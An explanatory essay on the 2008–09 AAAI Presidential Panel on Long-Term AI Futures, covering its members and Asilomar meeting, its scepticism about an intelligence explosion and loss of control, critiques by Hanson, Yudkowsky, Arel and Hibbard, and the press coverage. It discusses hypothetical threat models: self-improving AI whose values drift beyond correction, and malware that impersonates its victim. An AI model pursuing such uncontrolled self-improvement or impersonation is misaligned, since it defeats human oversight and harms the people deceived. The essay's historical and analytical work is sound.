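# The 2008–09 AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures and its worry about public alarm

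## What was the panel, and why was it convened?

The AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures was a group of 25 researchers who, in 2008 and 2009, assessed how artificial intelligence (AI) might affect society in the long run. Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher, convened the panel as president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. He chaired it with Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell University. Members met in February 2009 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. In August, the two chairs published a short interim report that expressed scepticism about predictions of catastrophe and recommended telling the public about that scepticism.

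AAAI was founded in 1979 as the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. It changed its name in March 2007 because so much of its membership and activity lay outside the United States. Its stated goals include promoting research, encouraging the responsible use of AI and increasing public understanding of the subject. Barbara Grosz and Peter Stone, two members of the panel, call it the field's oldest scientific society in *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence* (2018). A panel convened by its president could therefore claim to represent informed opinion among AI researchers, although it could not make rules for them.

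### The ideas under review

The panel's task was to respond to several predictions about machines that outthink people. The oldest came from I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked as a codebreaker at Bletchley Park. In 1965 Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could then design even better ones, a process Good called an "intelligence explosion". But progress could level off if each generation of machines has to work much harder than the last for a smaller gain.

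Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. The panel's work centred on the same fear of losing control, meaning that AI systems would act against human wishes in ways people could not correct. Horvitz traced this worry back to Good. John Markoff, who covered the panel for The New York Times, said in a comment on the blog post *Imagining the Singularity in 1965…* (2009) that he had learned this history from interviewing Horvitz.

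Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction author at San Diego State University, popularised the word "singularity" for the point at which smarter-than-human machines change the world too fast to foresee. He set out the idea at a symposium sponsored by a NASA research centre, in the essay *The Coming Technological Singularity: How to Survive in the Post-Human Era* (Vinge, 1993). In the abstract, he predicted that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist "within thirty years", or by 2023, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards.

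Other technologists accepted much of this picture but disagreed about whether to welcome it. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who wrote *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), expected very intelligent machines to bring longer lives and great wealth. He answered the fear of losing control by saying that AI would be embedded in human bodies and brains and so "will reflect our values because it will be us" (quoted in Hibbard, 2010, *AI is a Threat Despite Calming Voices*). Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, found such machines plausible and unnerving, and in 2000 he suggested restricting the technology worldwide.

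The panel had to address hopes about AI as well as fears. In their interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009), the chairs, Horvitz and Selman, used "radical outcomes" for both the utopias and the catastrophes that futurists and fiction writers predict. They argued that even the utopias frighten people, because they too involve drastic change and often assume that humans will no longer be in charge. On this view, Kurzweil's optimism could contribute to public alarm, meaning widespread fear of AI among non-experts, whether or not that fear is justified.

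### Why Horvitz acted

Horvitz explained his reasons to Markoff in The New York Times' *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009). He felt that AI researchers would eventually have to make some kind of statement, given "the rising voice of the technorati" and of people worried about intelligent machines. By "technorati" he meant prominent technology enthusiasts whose views were spreading in Silicon Valley and beyond. Horvitz thought something had changed in the previous five to eight years. "Technologists are replacing religion," he said, comparing the appeal of their ideas to that of the Rapture, when some Christians believe the faithful will be taken up to heaven as the end of the world approaches.

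The comparison suggests that Horvitz saw the singularity partly as a cultural phenomenon whose following did not depend on technical evidence. He had some reason to think that following was growing. Singularity University opened its first courses in the summer of 2009, and a film of Kurzweil's book was on the way. Horvitz and Selman mentioned the book and the film when they reported that some panellists sensed urgency among non-experts.

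The mood inside the field was much more subdued. The chairs wrote that AI scientists openly described the pace of progress as somewhat disappointing given the hopes of earlier years. Earlier disappointments had sometimes been followed by AI winters, periods in which funding for AI and interest in it collapsed.

Public excitement was probably not the only motive. Horvitz had chosen "AI in the Open World" as the theme of his 2007–2009 presidency, and in his slides *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2016), he presented the panel as growing out of that interest in how AI systems behave and affect society once they leave the laboratory. Grosz and Stone likewise recall that he intended "a largely field-internal reflection on the state of AI". This is hard to reconcile fully with his remarks in 2009 about having to make a statement. Horvitz most likely wanted both a frank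 conversation among researchers and something to tell the public afterwards.

### The mandate and the members

The terms of reference, still on AAAI's website, reflect both aims. The panel was to consider what successes AI might achieve and when, including the prospect that machines would match or surpass human intelligence "in a variety of ways". It was also to conduct a "review and response" to concerns about loss of control, and to consider the economic, legal and ethical effects of capable machines. Finally, members were to think about what researchers could do in advance to improve the outcome, such as adopting research guidelines or policies to constrain how autonomous systems behave.

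The terms name Good and Vinge, and also mention films about machines that escape control and Isaac Asimov's "Laws of Robotics", the fictional rules that keep robots in his stories from harming people. The panel's report would address the "myths and potential realities" of anxieties about the long-term future. That wording left open how much of the fear was justified. It also gave the panel two jobs, finding out through research whether the fears were well founded and responding to them, partly through communication.

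The panel had 25 members, including both chairs. Most were well-established computer scientists from universities, such as Tom Mitchell, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University; Sebastian Thrun, known for work on self-driving cars; and Andrew Ng, who later became one of the best-known figures in deep learning. Margaret Boden, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, was one of the few who worked mainly outside computer science. *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016) describes the panel as a group of AI experts joined by scholars of cognitive science, philosophy and law. That report comes from the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), which Horvitz founded at Stanford University in 2014 as a successor to the panel. In 2009 Horvitz and Selman called the members "thoughtful computer scientists", and the panel itself saw a need to bring in more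 ethicists, psychologists and legal scholars.

Vinge, Kurzweil and Joy were not members, so the panel consisted of one profession assessing claims that came largely from outside it. Its members knew better than almost anyone what AI systems could do in 2009. They also had a stake in their field's reputation, and no member was there to argue the other side.

### From phone calls to an interim report

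The panel began with several months of discussion by email and phone. Its members divided into three focus groups, whose names differ between AAAI's website and the interim report.

| Name on AAAI's website | Name in the interim report | Chair | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pace, Concerns, Control, Guidelines | Pace, Concerns, Control | David McAllester | Popular hopes and fears, the intelligence explosion, loss of control |
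| Potentially Disruptive Advances: Nature and Timing | Shorter-Term Challenges | Milind Tambe | Privacy, cooperation between people and machines, malicious uses of AI |
| Ethical and Legal Challenges | Ethical and Legal Issues | David Waltz | Liability for autonomous systems, machines that simulate emotion |

The second group's name is the only one that differs in a way that affects its subject. One version refers to disruptive advances, which might be five years away or fifty, while the interim report's version limits the group to the near term. Grosz's 2015 slides, *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, combine the two as "Potential Disruptive Advances Over the Short-term". AAAI had asked the panel to consider when AI might succeed, but that question seems to have been dropped, as the interim report doesn't estimate when any particular advance would arrive.

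The groups met in private at Asilomar on 21 and 22 February 2009. This report uses AAAI's dates because AAAI organised the meeting, but The New York Times gave 25 February and AI100 later described a three-day meeting. A photograph of the attendees on AAAI's website shows 19 of the 25 members. Grosz and Stone are not in it, which is relevant when reading their later account of the panel.

Members first discussed the results with other scientists on 15 July 2009, in a one-hour session at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI), one of the field's main conferences, in Pasadena, California. Horvitz and Selman moderated the session. The programme, IJCAI's *AAAI Study on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009), listed six other members to present highlights: Tom Dietterich, Mitchell, David Parkes, Edwina Rissland, Tambe and Waltz. It did not list McAllester, whose group had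 dealt with loss of control. The New York Times published its article ten days after the session, and the interim report followed in August.

### The model of 1975

The organizers chose Asilomar because biologists had met there in February 1975 to discuss recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining genetic material from different organisms. The technique promised new drugs, such as insulin made by engineered bacteria, but researchers feared they might accidentally create new diseases. They had already stopped some experiments voluntarily, and met to decide whether and how to resume them.

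About 150 people attended, most of them scientists from the United States, along with representatives of companies and government agencies. Lawyers also took part in the four-day event, according to *The Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Takes Place*. The organisers also admitted journalists, 16 of them according to Cobb (2025) in *Money and murder*. The participants concluded that most research could go ahead with safety precautions, including containment, but that some experiments should remain off limits. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines for the research, which the Embryo Project Encyclopedia describes as a result of the conference.

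Horvitz and Selman admired this precedent for its sense of social responsibility, and hoped to produce a report as crisp and digestible for scientists and the public as the one from 1975. But they wrote that "the symbolism stops there", and that they had picked Asilomar mainly because it was a fabulous place for a reflective meeting. The biologists had faced an urgent problem in a fast-moving field that had just imposed a moratorium on itself, while AI had shown "relatively graceful, ongoing progress".

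Selman returned to the comparison some years later in a set of slides, *Intelligence Explosion*. He wrote that the 1975 experiments posed immediate risks to researchers and the population, and that physical containment did much to address them. AI had no such obvious remedy. Researchers might agree to ban autonomous lethal drones, for example, but the underlying technology would be much harder to restrict because self-driving cars and automated trading need it too. Horvitz, however, told The New York Times in 2009 that some AI research might have to take place in a high-security laboratory.

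These differences are real, and given the evidence in 2009, the chairs had good reason to see less urgency in their own field. Another difference is that the first warnings in 1975 came from the scientists doing the experiments, while in 2009 the AI researchers were deciding how to respond to pressure that came mostly from outside their field. The biologists also debated in front of reporters, whereas the public could learn how the AI researchers had weighed the arguments only from what the researchers chose to publish.

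### The missing final report

Horvitz and Selman presented their brief August 2009 document as background and a "high-level summarization of several findings", and noted that the panel had not yet issued its final report. Three years later the publisher Springer reprinted the text as *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* in a book of essays, *Singularity Hypotheses*, with short responses by Vinge and the computer scientist Itamar Arel. The reprint's abstract still describes the final report as not yet issued.

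No final report appears to have come out. AAAI's page on the panel has only the chairs' interim report, the slides from the IJCAI briefing and a link to the newspaper article. AI100's 2016 account mentions "a short written report" and nothing longer, and in 2018 Grosz and Stone referred readers to the same AAAI page for the panel's findings. Microsoft's research website lists *Asilomar Study on Long-Term AI Features*, by Horvitz and Selman, but describes it as highlights of the study. AAAI did publish a report from a comparable project under a later president, Francesca Rossi. It came out in March 2025 and covers 17 topics, according to AIhub's *AAAI 2025 presidential panel on the future of AI research* (2025).

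Horvitz and Selman wrote that the experts were "overall" sceptical and that "some panelists" wanted more research on the intelligence explosion, but they did not name those panellists or say how many there were. This limits what anyone can now say about the panel.

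## What did the panel conclude about losing control of AI, and did it give good reasons?

The panel doubted that people would lose control of AI on a large scale, but it published almost none of its reasoning. In one sentence of AAAI's interim report, Horvitz and Selman described "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a "coming singularity" and "the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems". They gave no argument for this skepticism there.

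Panel members did ask for two kinds of research. They broadly agreed that AI needed better methods for "understanding and verifying the range of behaviors of complex computational systems", to reduce unexpected outcomes. Verifying a program means showing, by proof or systematic checking, that it will stay within set limits whatever input it receives. Some panellists also wanted researchers to define "intelligence explosion" more carefully and distinguish between kinds of explosion. They expected this work to show how likely each kind was and what risks it carried.

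The second request is hard to reconcile with the panel's scepticism. An "intelligence explosion" could mean that machines go from human ability to something far beyond it within a week, or that the same change takes thirty years. An expert could confidently reject the first version and have no firm view on the second. If the term still needed defining, it's unclear which version the panel thought unlikely.

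The qualifier "large-scale" also matters, because the panel did expect smaller failures. Horvitz warned that researchers were close to building systems too complex and opaque for people to understand, according to *Smart machines* (Campbell, 2009), a New Scientist article about the panel's July briefing. Peter Szolovits, an AI researcher at MIT who was not on the panel, told Campbell that his phone ran thousands of lines of code and that he certainly hadn't verified all of them.

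### The nearer problems

The panel's other two groups produced more specific findings. Milind Tambe's group, which looked at shorter-term challenges, wanted more research on using AI to protect privacy, for instance by letting organisations personalise their services without exposing their users. It also wanted machines that complement human work and can pass control back to people smoothly. For that, systems would have to get better at explaining their reasoning, goals and uncertainty.

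The same group worried that criminals and hostile governments might use AI. The chairs knew of no such case yet, but they could imagine malware that studied a person for a long time before acting in secret. Campbell described an example from the briefing, in which thieves plant a virus on a smartphone that monitors the owner's messages, email, diary and bank details, then impersonates the owner with little further guidance. Most of the researchers thought they could build such a virus themselves, and Tom Mitchell said of organised crime, "If we could do it, they could."

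David Waltz's group considered who should be liable when an autonomous system causes harm that nobody foresaw. The question could become pressing if machines began to choose medical treatments or select targets for weapons. The group also discussed machines that appear to care about people but have no feelings. Horvitz had built one such system, a voice-based program that asked patients about their symptoms. When a mother said that her child had diarrhoea, the face on the screen replied, "Oh no, sorry to hear that." The New York Times reported that a physician praised the idea and told Horvitz, "I have no time for that." Attendees also told the newspaper that robots that could kill autonomously already existed or soon would, and that AI might destroy a growing range of jobs.

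The panel was willing to prepare for harms that had not yet happened, at least when members could see how someone would cause them. The chairs recommended work on security and intrusion detection "in advance of evidence of such criminal efforts". But members could not see how anyone would get to an intelligence explosion, and most of them seem to have taken this as a reason to doubt it.

### The argument from missing projects

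Campbell's account of the briefing is the best evidence of the panel's reasoning. Members said they agreed unanimously that human-level AI, meaning a system with expertise across a range of domains, was possible in principle. Their estimates of when it might arrive ranged from 20 to 1,000 years. They also accepted that machines could in theory build better machines in a runaway chain, but most doubted that this would happen in the foreseeable future, because no current projects seemed likely to lead to systems that could improve themselves. Tom Dietterich of Oregon State University added that much AI research aimed at "idiot-savants", systems that do one narrow task well.

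This is a good argument about the short term. If a project would need at least ten years to produce a self-improving system, and no such project existed in 2009, an intelligence explosion before 2019 would be very unlikely. But the argument doesn't rule out an explosion by 2030 or 2050, because a project could start after 2009. DeepMind, whose founders aimed to build general AI, started in 2010. To extend the argument to later decades, the panel would have needed reasons to think that nobody would try, or that anyone who tried would need a very long time.

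The panel had some grounds for the second claim. After more than fifty years of work, many AI researchers were disappointed with their field's progress. In one of the two commentaries printed with the 2012 reprint of AAAI's interim report, Itamar Arel said he thought this disappointment had shaped the panel's conclusions. Without a breakthrough, he wrote, people are confined to a narrow interpretation of what AI is. He thought a breakthrough might well come in the "not so distant future", probably inspired by neuroscience, which he said had already prompted deep machine learning. Arel didn't show that a breakthrough was likely, only that slow progress in the past was weak evidence against one. He wanted researchers to assume that human-level AI was plausible and ask how long people would be able to control its development. He warned that dismissing such scenarios could prove "a historical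 mistake of epic proportions".

The panel's own estimates also weaken the argument. A member who thought human-level AI might be 20 years away was allowing for it by 2029. A system with broad expertise could be competent at AI research, so that member was also allowing for machines that could do such research by then. This is the first step in Good's argument for an intelligence explosion. Panelists could still reasonably have doubted the next step, for example because each improvement might be harder to find than the last, but neither Campbell nor the chairs recorded anyone making that case.

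Counting projects may have been the wrong test anyway. Vernor Vinge, who wrote the other commentary, agreed with the panel that explicit AI research was only part of a much larger undertaking, since demand for better computing, communication and automation was "coming from almost all directions". If so, important steps towards self-improving systems could come from work that nobody would have listed as a self-improvement project. Vinge's friendly commentary did not use this point against the panel. He especially endorsed its call for better collaboration between people and machines, which he considered the most important way to secure a good outcome. He also thought the singularity differed from climate change because only part of the discussion was about avoiding disaster. He expected more and more people to get involved, "mostly for happy reasons", so nobody needed to "cry in the wilderness".

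Experts have sometimes failed to foresee a breakthrough that was about to happen. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, likes an example from physics, quoted in the blog post *AI Researchers On AI Risk*. Ernest Rutherford confidently declared that extracting energy from atoms would never be feasible. Less than 24 hours later, Leo Szilard thought of the neutron-induced chain reaction. Russell picked a striking case, and plenty of confident negative forecasts have turned out to be right. Physicists also took another nine years to build a working reactor, so there was some time to prepare. Still, the example shows that an expert's failure to see how something could be done may be weak evidence that it is far off.

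### What "overall" covered

David McAllester of the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago chaired the group that dealt with loss of control, and he was much less sceptical than the chairs' summary suggests. In July 2009 he discussed the singularity with Lance Fortnow, a theoretical computer scientist, who reported the conversation on his blog. McAllester wouldn't commit to a date, but he said the singularity could happen in the next couple of decades and would definitely happen eventually. He expected two milestones, the first being "operational sentience", when people could easily converse with computers. People would notice it when automated help systems became genuinely helpful, and later computers would be fun to talk to. The second was an "AI chain reaction", in which a computer improves itself and then repeats the process. Only then would computers be able to do everything that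 humans can.

Fortnow disagreed for a different reason from the panel's. He believed that people have a self-awareness and a way of reasoning that computers can never match, so there would never be a singularity. "We are more than Turing machines," he wrote, referring to the standard mathematical model of what computers can calculate. The panel had unanimously rejected this kind of objection when it accepted that human-level AI was possible in principle. It was sceptical about timing and likelihood, which are harder to settle by argument.

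In November 2009, McAllester gave a 10 per cent chance of a singularity within 25 years and a 90 per cent chance within 75. This may explain how he could sit on the panel without openly disagreeing, since he could call a singularity unlikely by 2034 and still regard it as nearly certain eventually. The chairs attached no dates to their verdict, so readers could easily mistake doubts about the next few decades for doubts about the whole future.

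He also told a Pittsburgh newspaper that the singularity would be an "incredibly dangerous scenario", according to *AI Researchers On AI Risk*. When a correspondent later asked him why the panel was comfortable, he replied that many people had supported the wording, but that he personally thought nobody should dismiss a chain reaction in the next few decades. He added that he was trying his very hardest to make it happen.

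In the years that followed, McAllester argued that nobody could really predict when human-level AI would arrive, so he thought it prudent to study how to make AI friendly to people. He recalled that John McCarthy, one of the field's founders, used to say it would take between five and five hundred years. McAllester expected the early stages of general AI to be safe and to let researchers test ideas such as giving machines the mission of serving someone. In 2015 he said it would feel like hubris to be 99 per cent certain of safety for fifty years. More recently he has proposed a law limiting general AI systems to acting as personal advocates, each pursuing one person's requests within the law.

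Horvitz had doubts as well. In a later interview, he said that thinking a virtual receptionist could lead to something that takes over the world was like expecting a kite to evolve into a 747 on its own. But he didn't find the singularity ridiculous. He said that there had been a mix of views and that his own feelings were mixed.

Tom Mitchell told The New York Times that he had arrived at Asilomar very optimistic about AI and convinced that Bill Joy and Ray Kurzweil were far off in their predictions. He said the meeting made him want to be more outspoken, "in particular" about "the vast amounts of data collected about our personal lives". Personal data was the one issue he named, and it belongs with the panel's nearer-term problems. He didn't say that he had come to agree with Joy or Kurzweil, though readers could get that impression because the article opened with fears of machines outsmarting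 people.

At least one senior member of the panel took an intelligence explosion seriously, and he had led the relevant group. The chairs' summary probably described the majority view accurately, but it was much less useful for judging how confident the experts were, or whether those who had thought hardest about control were the most or least worried.

### Should outsiders have deferred to the panel?

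In November 2009 Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, brought up the panel in an online exchange with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worked at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small non-profit concerned with making advanced AI safe. Yudkowsky had said that hardly any academics apart from Hanson and the philosopher Nick Bostrom had seriously considered his arguments, so he felt little need to explain why others disagreed. Hanson replied that world-class AI experts had looked at the idea of an intelligence explosion and were sceptical. He asked how many of Yudkowsky's words they would have to read before their disagreement counted.

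Hanson had a good case. The panellists understood how people build AI systems, and the chairs wrote that they had reviewed earlier work on the subject. Hanson found it hard to believe that they had overlooked the central idea that smarter machines might improve themselves faster. Yudkowsky could not blame them for missing his own version, because he had not put his main arguments into a compact paper for a standard journal. He had also not written to any panellist to ask for their reasons. Hanson suspected that each side was waiting for the other to acknowledge its higher status. If so, they would never talk, and Yudkowsky could go on ignoring the experts because they had not answered him.

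Hanson also drew on his research into disagreement. In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that two ideally rational people who start from the same beliefs cannot have different estimates if each knows the other's estimate, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on. Real people fall short of this ideal, but Hanson thought the result still gave them reason to take disagreement seriously.

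Yudkowsky answered that the theorem's conditions were nowhere near being met. He said the panellists did not know his arguments, and he saw no sign that they had broken the problem into parts and analysed each one. They might simply have exchanged quick impressions. He thought well of Horvitz and said he would listen if Horvitz brought him an argument he hadn't considered. But the interim report listed no arguments, and he thought even distinguished scientists should have to explain their reasoning.

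In an earlier blog post, *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky had argued that a machine's ability would probably rise very fast if it rose explosively at all. A processor running at two gigahertz performs about 10<sup>15</sup> steps in a week and about 10<sup>19</sup> in a century, and he considered that range narrow. He thought his argument would still hold if the rise took two years. By default, he expected researchers with shallow insight to build a system that improved itself haphazardly. Its values might drift along the way, and would then freeze once it learned to improve itself reliably. A good rebuttal would have had to show that self-improvement would be slow or that people could correct a system's values as it went, and the chairs' document does not show either.

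An unexplained verdict should move an outsider more if the experts would probably have reached a different one had the danger been real. Suppose an outsider starts out thinking the risk is equally likely to be serious or negligible. Suppose also that a panel of this kind would report scepticism 95 per cent of the time if the risk were negligible, and 20 per cent of the time if it were serious. After hearing the sceptical verdict, the outsider should lower the probability of a serious risk from 50 to about 17 per cent. But if AI researchers tend to dismiss strange-sounding claims whether or not they are true, the 20 per cent figure might instead be 80, and the probability should fall only to about 46 per cent.

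Hanson in effect assumed something like the first case and Yudkowsky something like the second. The little that is known about the panel's reasoning favours Yudkowsky. The argument from missing projects would have seemed just as convincing in 2009 if an explosion had been due in 2040. Selman's later slides also favour him. Selman recalled that members wanted careful study but saw "no high urgency for immediate action", and that they found warnings from outside the field too alarmist. A warning's origin and tone are poor guides to whether it is true. Hanson was still right that Yudkowsky should have asked, since the correspondent who wrote to McAllester got a revealing answer from a single email.

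### How low is a low likelihood?

The chairs also reported the group's suggestion that scientists tell the public about the "low likelihood of the radical outcomes" and turn attention to "actionable, shorter-term challenges". Even if the panel was right about the likelihood, that alone doesn't justify the change of focus. The case for it also depends on how bad the outcomes would be and whether early work could prevent them.

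In a later study, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The sceptics, mainly forecasters with strong track records, gave a 0.12 per cent chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, while the concerned experts gave 20 per cent. Neither group moved much towards the other. The figures give an idea of what a sceptic might mean by "low", but they do not measure expert opinion in general, because the organisers chose people who disagreed.

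If such a catastrophe would kill all of the roughly 8 billion people now alive, the sceptics' probability of 0.12 per cent implies 9.6 million expected deaths. That is 960 times the toll of a cyberattack that is certain to kill 10,000 people. Research that removed just a tenth of the risk would save 960,000 lives in expectation. The panel's phrase could also describe a probability of one in a billion, at which the expected toll would be eight deaths and the cyberattack would clearly deserve more attention.

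The panel named two things that researchers could start on in 2009: verifying how complex systems behave and working out what an intelligence explosion would involve. This counts against the reply that there was nothing useful to do yet, although that would have been a better argument for concentrating on the near term than low likelihood was. If nobody knew what a self-improving system would look like, research on controlling one might have removed none of the risk, while work on privacy or malware could help people soon. The word "actionable" suggests that some members had this argument in mind.

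## Why did the panel worry about public alarm, and did its reassurance work?

Horvitz and Selman recommended reassuring the public but said little about what harm public alarm would do. Between 2009 and 2014, people in and around the panel mentioned three possible harms: fear might distract people from practical problems, lead to lasting opposition to AI, or slow useful research. Only distraction appears in the interim report. The warning about opposition came from Paul Berg, a biochemist who was not on the panel, and Horvitz raised the threat to research five years later, so neither statement is good evidence of what the panel thought in 2009.

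### Distraction, opposition and lost research

In AAAI's interim report, the chairs wrote that the public, science fiction writers and futurists tended to dwell on radical outcomes and overlook the many opportunities and problems of putting AI to use. On this view, people who worry about robot uprisings have less attention left for what companies do with their personal data. That is plausible, but the chairs gave no evidence for it, and an interest in robot uprisings could just as easily lead people to read about military drones.

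Berg had organised the 1975 Asilomar meeting on recombinant DNA and won a Nobel Prize in 1980. He told The New York Times that scientists should engage the public before alarm and opposition became unshakable. His example was genetically modified food, where the two sides had become entrenched and "people talk right past each other". Berg was recommending early conversation, not reassurance that a risk is low. His example also suggests that early conversation may not be enough. Biologists discussed the safety of genetic engineering, including laboratory accidents, in front of reporters in 1975, but this did not prevent the later fight over genetically modified food. Campbell pointed out that nobody had yet developed genetically modified crops at the time.

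Horvitz's 2014 memo, *One-Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence: Reflections and Framing*, proposed topics for AI100. In it, he asked how anxiety about losing control of machines might lead to "a slow down or shutdown of important AI research" that would otherwise help people. He noted that some considered this anxiety "premature or erroneous". His question was one of dozens in the memo, and he did not predict a shutdown. Grosz asked AI researchers much the same question in 2015.

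The memo explains why a shutdown would matter. Horvitz wrote that slow adoption of AI in areas such as healthcare was already causing unnecessary deaths, and he expected the harm from such delays to keep outweighing the concerns some people had voiced. If a hospital system would save 1,000 lives a year, a five-year delay would mean 5,000 avoidable deaths. But he did not blame the existing delays on fear. His 2016 summary of AI100's first report listed "regulatory, professional, and commercial obstacles" in healthcare. Someone who fears superintelligence might not object to software that predicts infections, so the argument is incomplete without a reason to expect the fear to spread from one to the other.

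In the interim report, the chairs did not predict funding cuts or another AI winter. Past AI winters came from disappointment, whereas frightened people expect AI to become too powerful. Playing down radical outcomes could reduce both disappointment and alarm, since it lowers hopes as well as fears. But the panel also wanted to teach people about AI's promise for improving human life "in numerous ways", which might calm them and still lead to another disappointment.

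The panel may have made its recommendation more because it disliked the outside warnings than because it expected them to cause harm. About five years later, Selman recalled that the warnings had seemed too alarmist and perhaps "over-hyped". Scientists often want to correct a popular belief they think is wrong, even if they have not worked out what harm it does.

### What the panel wanted to tell people

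The proposed remedy was outreach to "people and organizations". Scientists would call radical outcomes unlikely, point to shorter-term challenges, describe the good that AI could do, and explain why they felt comfortable. That explanation mattered most, because it would have let outsiders check the reassurance, but the chairs never published one. They also didn't say who would do the outreach or how to tell whether it had worked.

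By 2014 Horvitz had a broader idea of how to respond to fear. He wrote that anxieties "need to be addressed even if they are unwarranted", and that studies could do this by showing that the feared outcomes were infeasible or by finding ways to make them less likely. Research that makes a bad outcome less likely is useful even if the fear is justified, whereas reassurance then does harm, because people who feel safe have less reason to prepare. In 2009 the panel had asked for some protective research on verifying how complex systems behave, but the chairs left it out of the message for the public.

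Horvitz also asked how popular media and stories contribute to the public's fears, and suggested experiments that simulate future machines so that psychologists can study people's reactions before the real ones exist. In 2009 the chairs had described these fears without citing any survey or experiment.

### How the press covered the panel

The articles in The New York Times and New Scientist came out two days apart in July 2009, before the interim report. The Times had already mentioned that a report was due later that year, and nothing suggests that the chairs wrote it to correct the coverage.

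The New York Times ran John Markoff's article under the headline "Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man". It began with a robot that could find its own power sockets, computer viruses that nobody could stop, and Predator drones. The caption under a photograph of the robot read, "Servant now, master later?" Markoff described the scientists as "impressed and alarmed" by advances in AI, and wrote that they were debating whether to limit research that might lead to loss of control. He reported only later in the article that they considered machines like HAL, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, to be a long way off. They also generally discounted the possibility of "highly centralized superintelligences".

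Someone who read only the headline and opening would have thought the panel was worried about something it considered unlikely. But Markoff had grounds for writing about limits on research. The panel's terms of reference included research guidelines, and Horvitz had told him that some work might need a high-security laboratory. Horvitz's 2016 slides also list "research guidelines" and "relevance of containment" among the panel's longer-term findings. The chairs mentioned neither in the interim report, so the newspaper may have given a fuller account of this part of the discussion than the chairs' report.

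The panel's advice also made frightening coverage more likely. Members wanted people to think about nearer dangers, but these included autonomous weapons, lost jobs and criminals with intelligent computer viruses. The scientists told Markoff that some viruses had reached a "cockroach" stage of machine intelligence, because nobody could exterminate them. A journalist could easily combine this with the older fear of machines outsmarting people, and The New York Times did so in its headline.

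Campbell's article in New Scientist opened similarly, with an invasion by intelligent machines, conscious computers and a smartphone virus that could mimic its victim. But Campbell then gave much more space to the panel's scepticism, including its reasons for doubting a runaway chain reaction. Dietterich told the magazine, "Perhaps the singularity is not the biggest of our worries." Campbell ended by assuring readers that the internet was not about to become self-aware.

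Arlidge (2009), in *Scientists Fear a Revolt by Killer Robots*, went much further. Writing for Times Online, the website of The Times and The Sunday Times of London, he claimed that scientists were so worried about creating dangerous machines that they had held a "secret meeting" about limiting their research, and that they feared scenarios from films such as *The Terminator* could come true. The Asilomar meeting had been private, but IJCAI had listed the July briefing in its programme, and Arlidge mentioned the briefing himself. Late in the article, he also wrote that the scientists had dismissed fears about the singularity as fanciful, which is hard to reconcile with his headline.

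Arlidge also presented the briefing's hypothetical smartphone virus as a real threat. He wrote that criminals were already working on such viruses and that AI was already helping them to steal identities. In New Scientist, Horvitz said that people could use the technology in "good ways and not so good ways". Arlidge quoted him as saying "good ways or scary ways", which is more frightening, though Horvitz may have said both.

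The experts Arlidge quoted on robot safety were not on the panel. Alan Winfield of the University of the West of England wanted new robots to go through something like clinical trials. Noel Sharkey of the University of Sheffield warned that police might soon use armed robots during riots. According to Times Higher Education's *Danger, danger* (2009), Sharkey was seeking publicity at the time for his objections to military robots, and a press briefing in August led to more dramatic stories. Some of the alarm in the British press would probably have appeared without the panel.

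In the blog post about his conversation with McAllester, Fortnow complained that The New York Times' front-page article read "a bit like a bad science fiction story". He knew several of the panellists and considered them reasonable, but the views of McAllester, who was on the panel, also sounded like science fiction.

*Imagining the Singularity in 1965…* records almost the opposite reaction from another blogger, who gathered from The New York Times that the panel had concentrated on near-term issues and thought the conference didn't sound "terribly interesting". Two weeks later the blogger read the panel's terms of reference and was impressed that the researchers were "taking this seriously". A group of eminent scientists can make a fear more credible by agreeing to examine it, even if they then call it exaggerated.

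Nobody seems to have measured whether the panel's message made people less afraid, and two bloggers can't represent the public. The coverage suggests that the press conveyed the message poorly, because all three articles reported the scepticism but put frightening material first. Selman had a similar experience in January 2015, after contributing to an open letter on AI safety from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation. In Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015), he complained that the popular press "goes for this really extreme angle of superintelligence". The magazine accused journalists of lying about the letter, but then had to add an update to its own article admitting that it had underplayed the institute's interest in taking immediate action on superintelligence.

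### Was calming people the right aim?

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, objected to reassuring the public. In an August 2010 essay, he grouped the panel with Kurzweil and the computer scientist Jaron Lanier as "calming voices". He agreed that most films about AI are unrealistic and allowed that people might not need to fear losing control of machines. But he worried about what machines would do if they obeyed their owners. Given how much misery people have caused one another, he expected intelligent machines to create risks of mass unemployment, invasions of privacy, unstable financial markets and robot armies that keep dictators in power. He called for regulations, treaties and support for the unemployed.

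He also thought AI could create a new kind of inequality. People differ little in intelligence compared with how much machines, or people with enhanced brains, could differ. The best minds might speak languages that ordinary people could never learn. The law might give the two groups different rights, as it already does for adults, children and animals. If people needed money to buy intelligence and intelligence to make money, the poor would have no way to catch up.

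Hibbard was somewhat unfair to the panel. He quoted its advice to tell people that radical outcomes were unlikely, but not its advice to turn to nearer problems, and the panel had itself discussed privacy and jobs. His argument about timing was also loose, because showing that a machine is possible doesn't settle when it will arrive. He expected machines much more intelligent than humans within the lifetimes of children already born, because minds are physical and technology can do anything that is physically possible.

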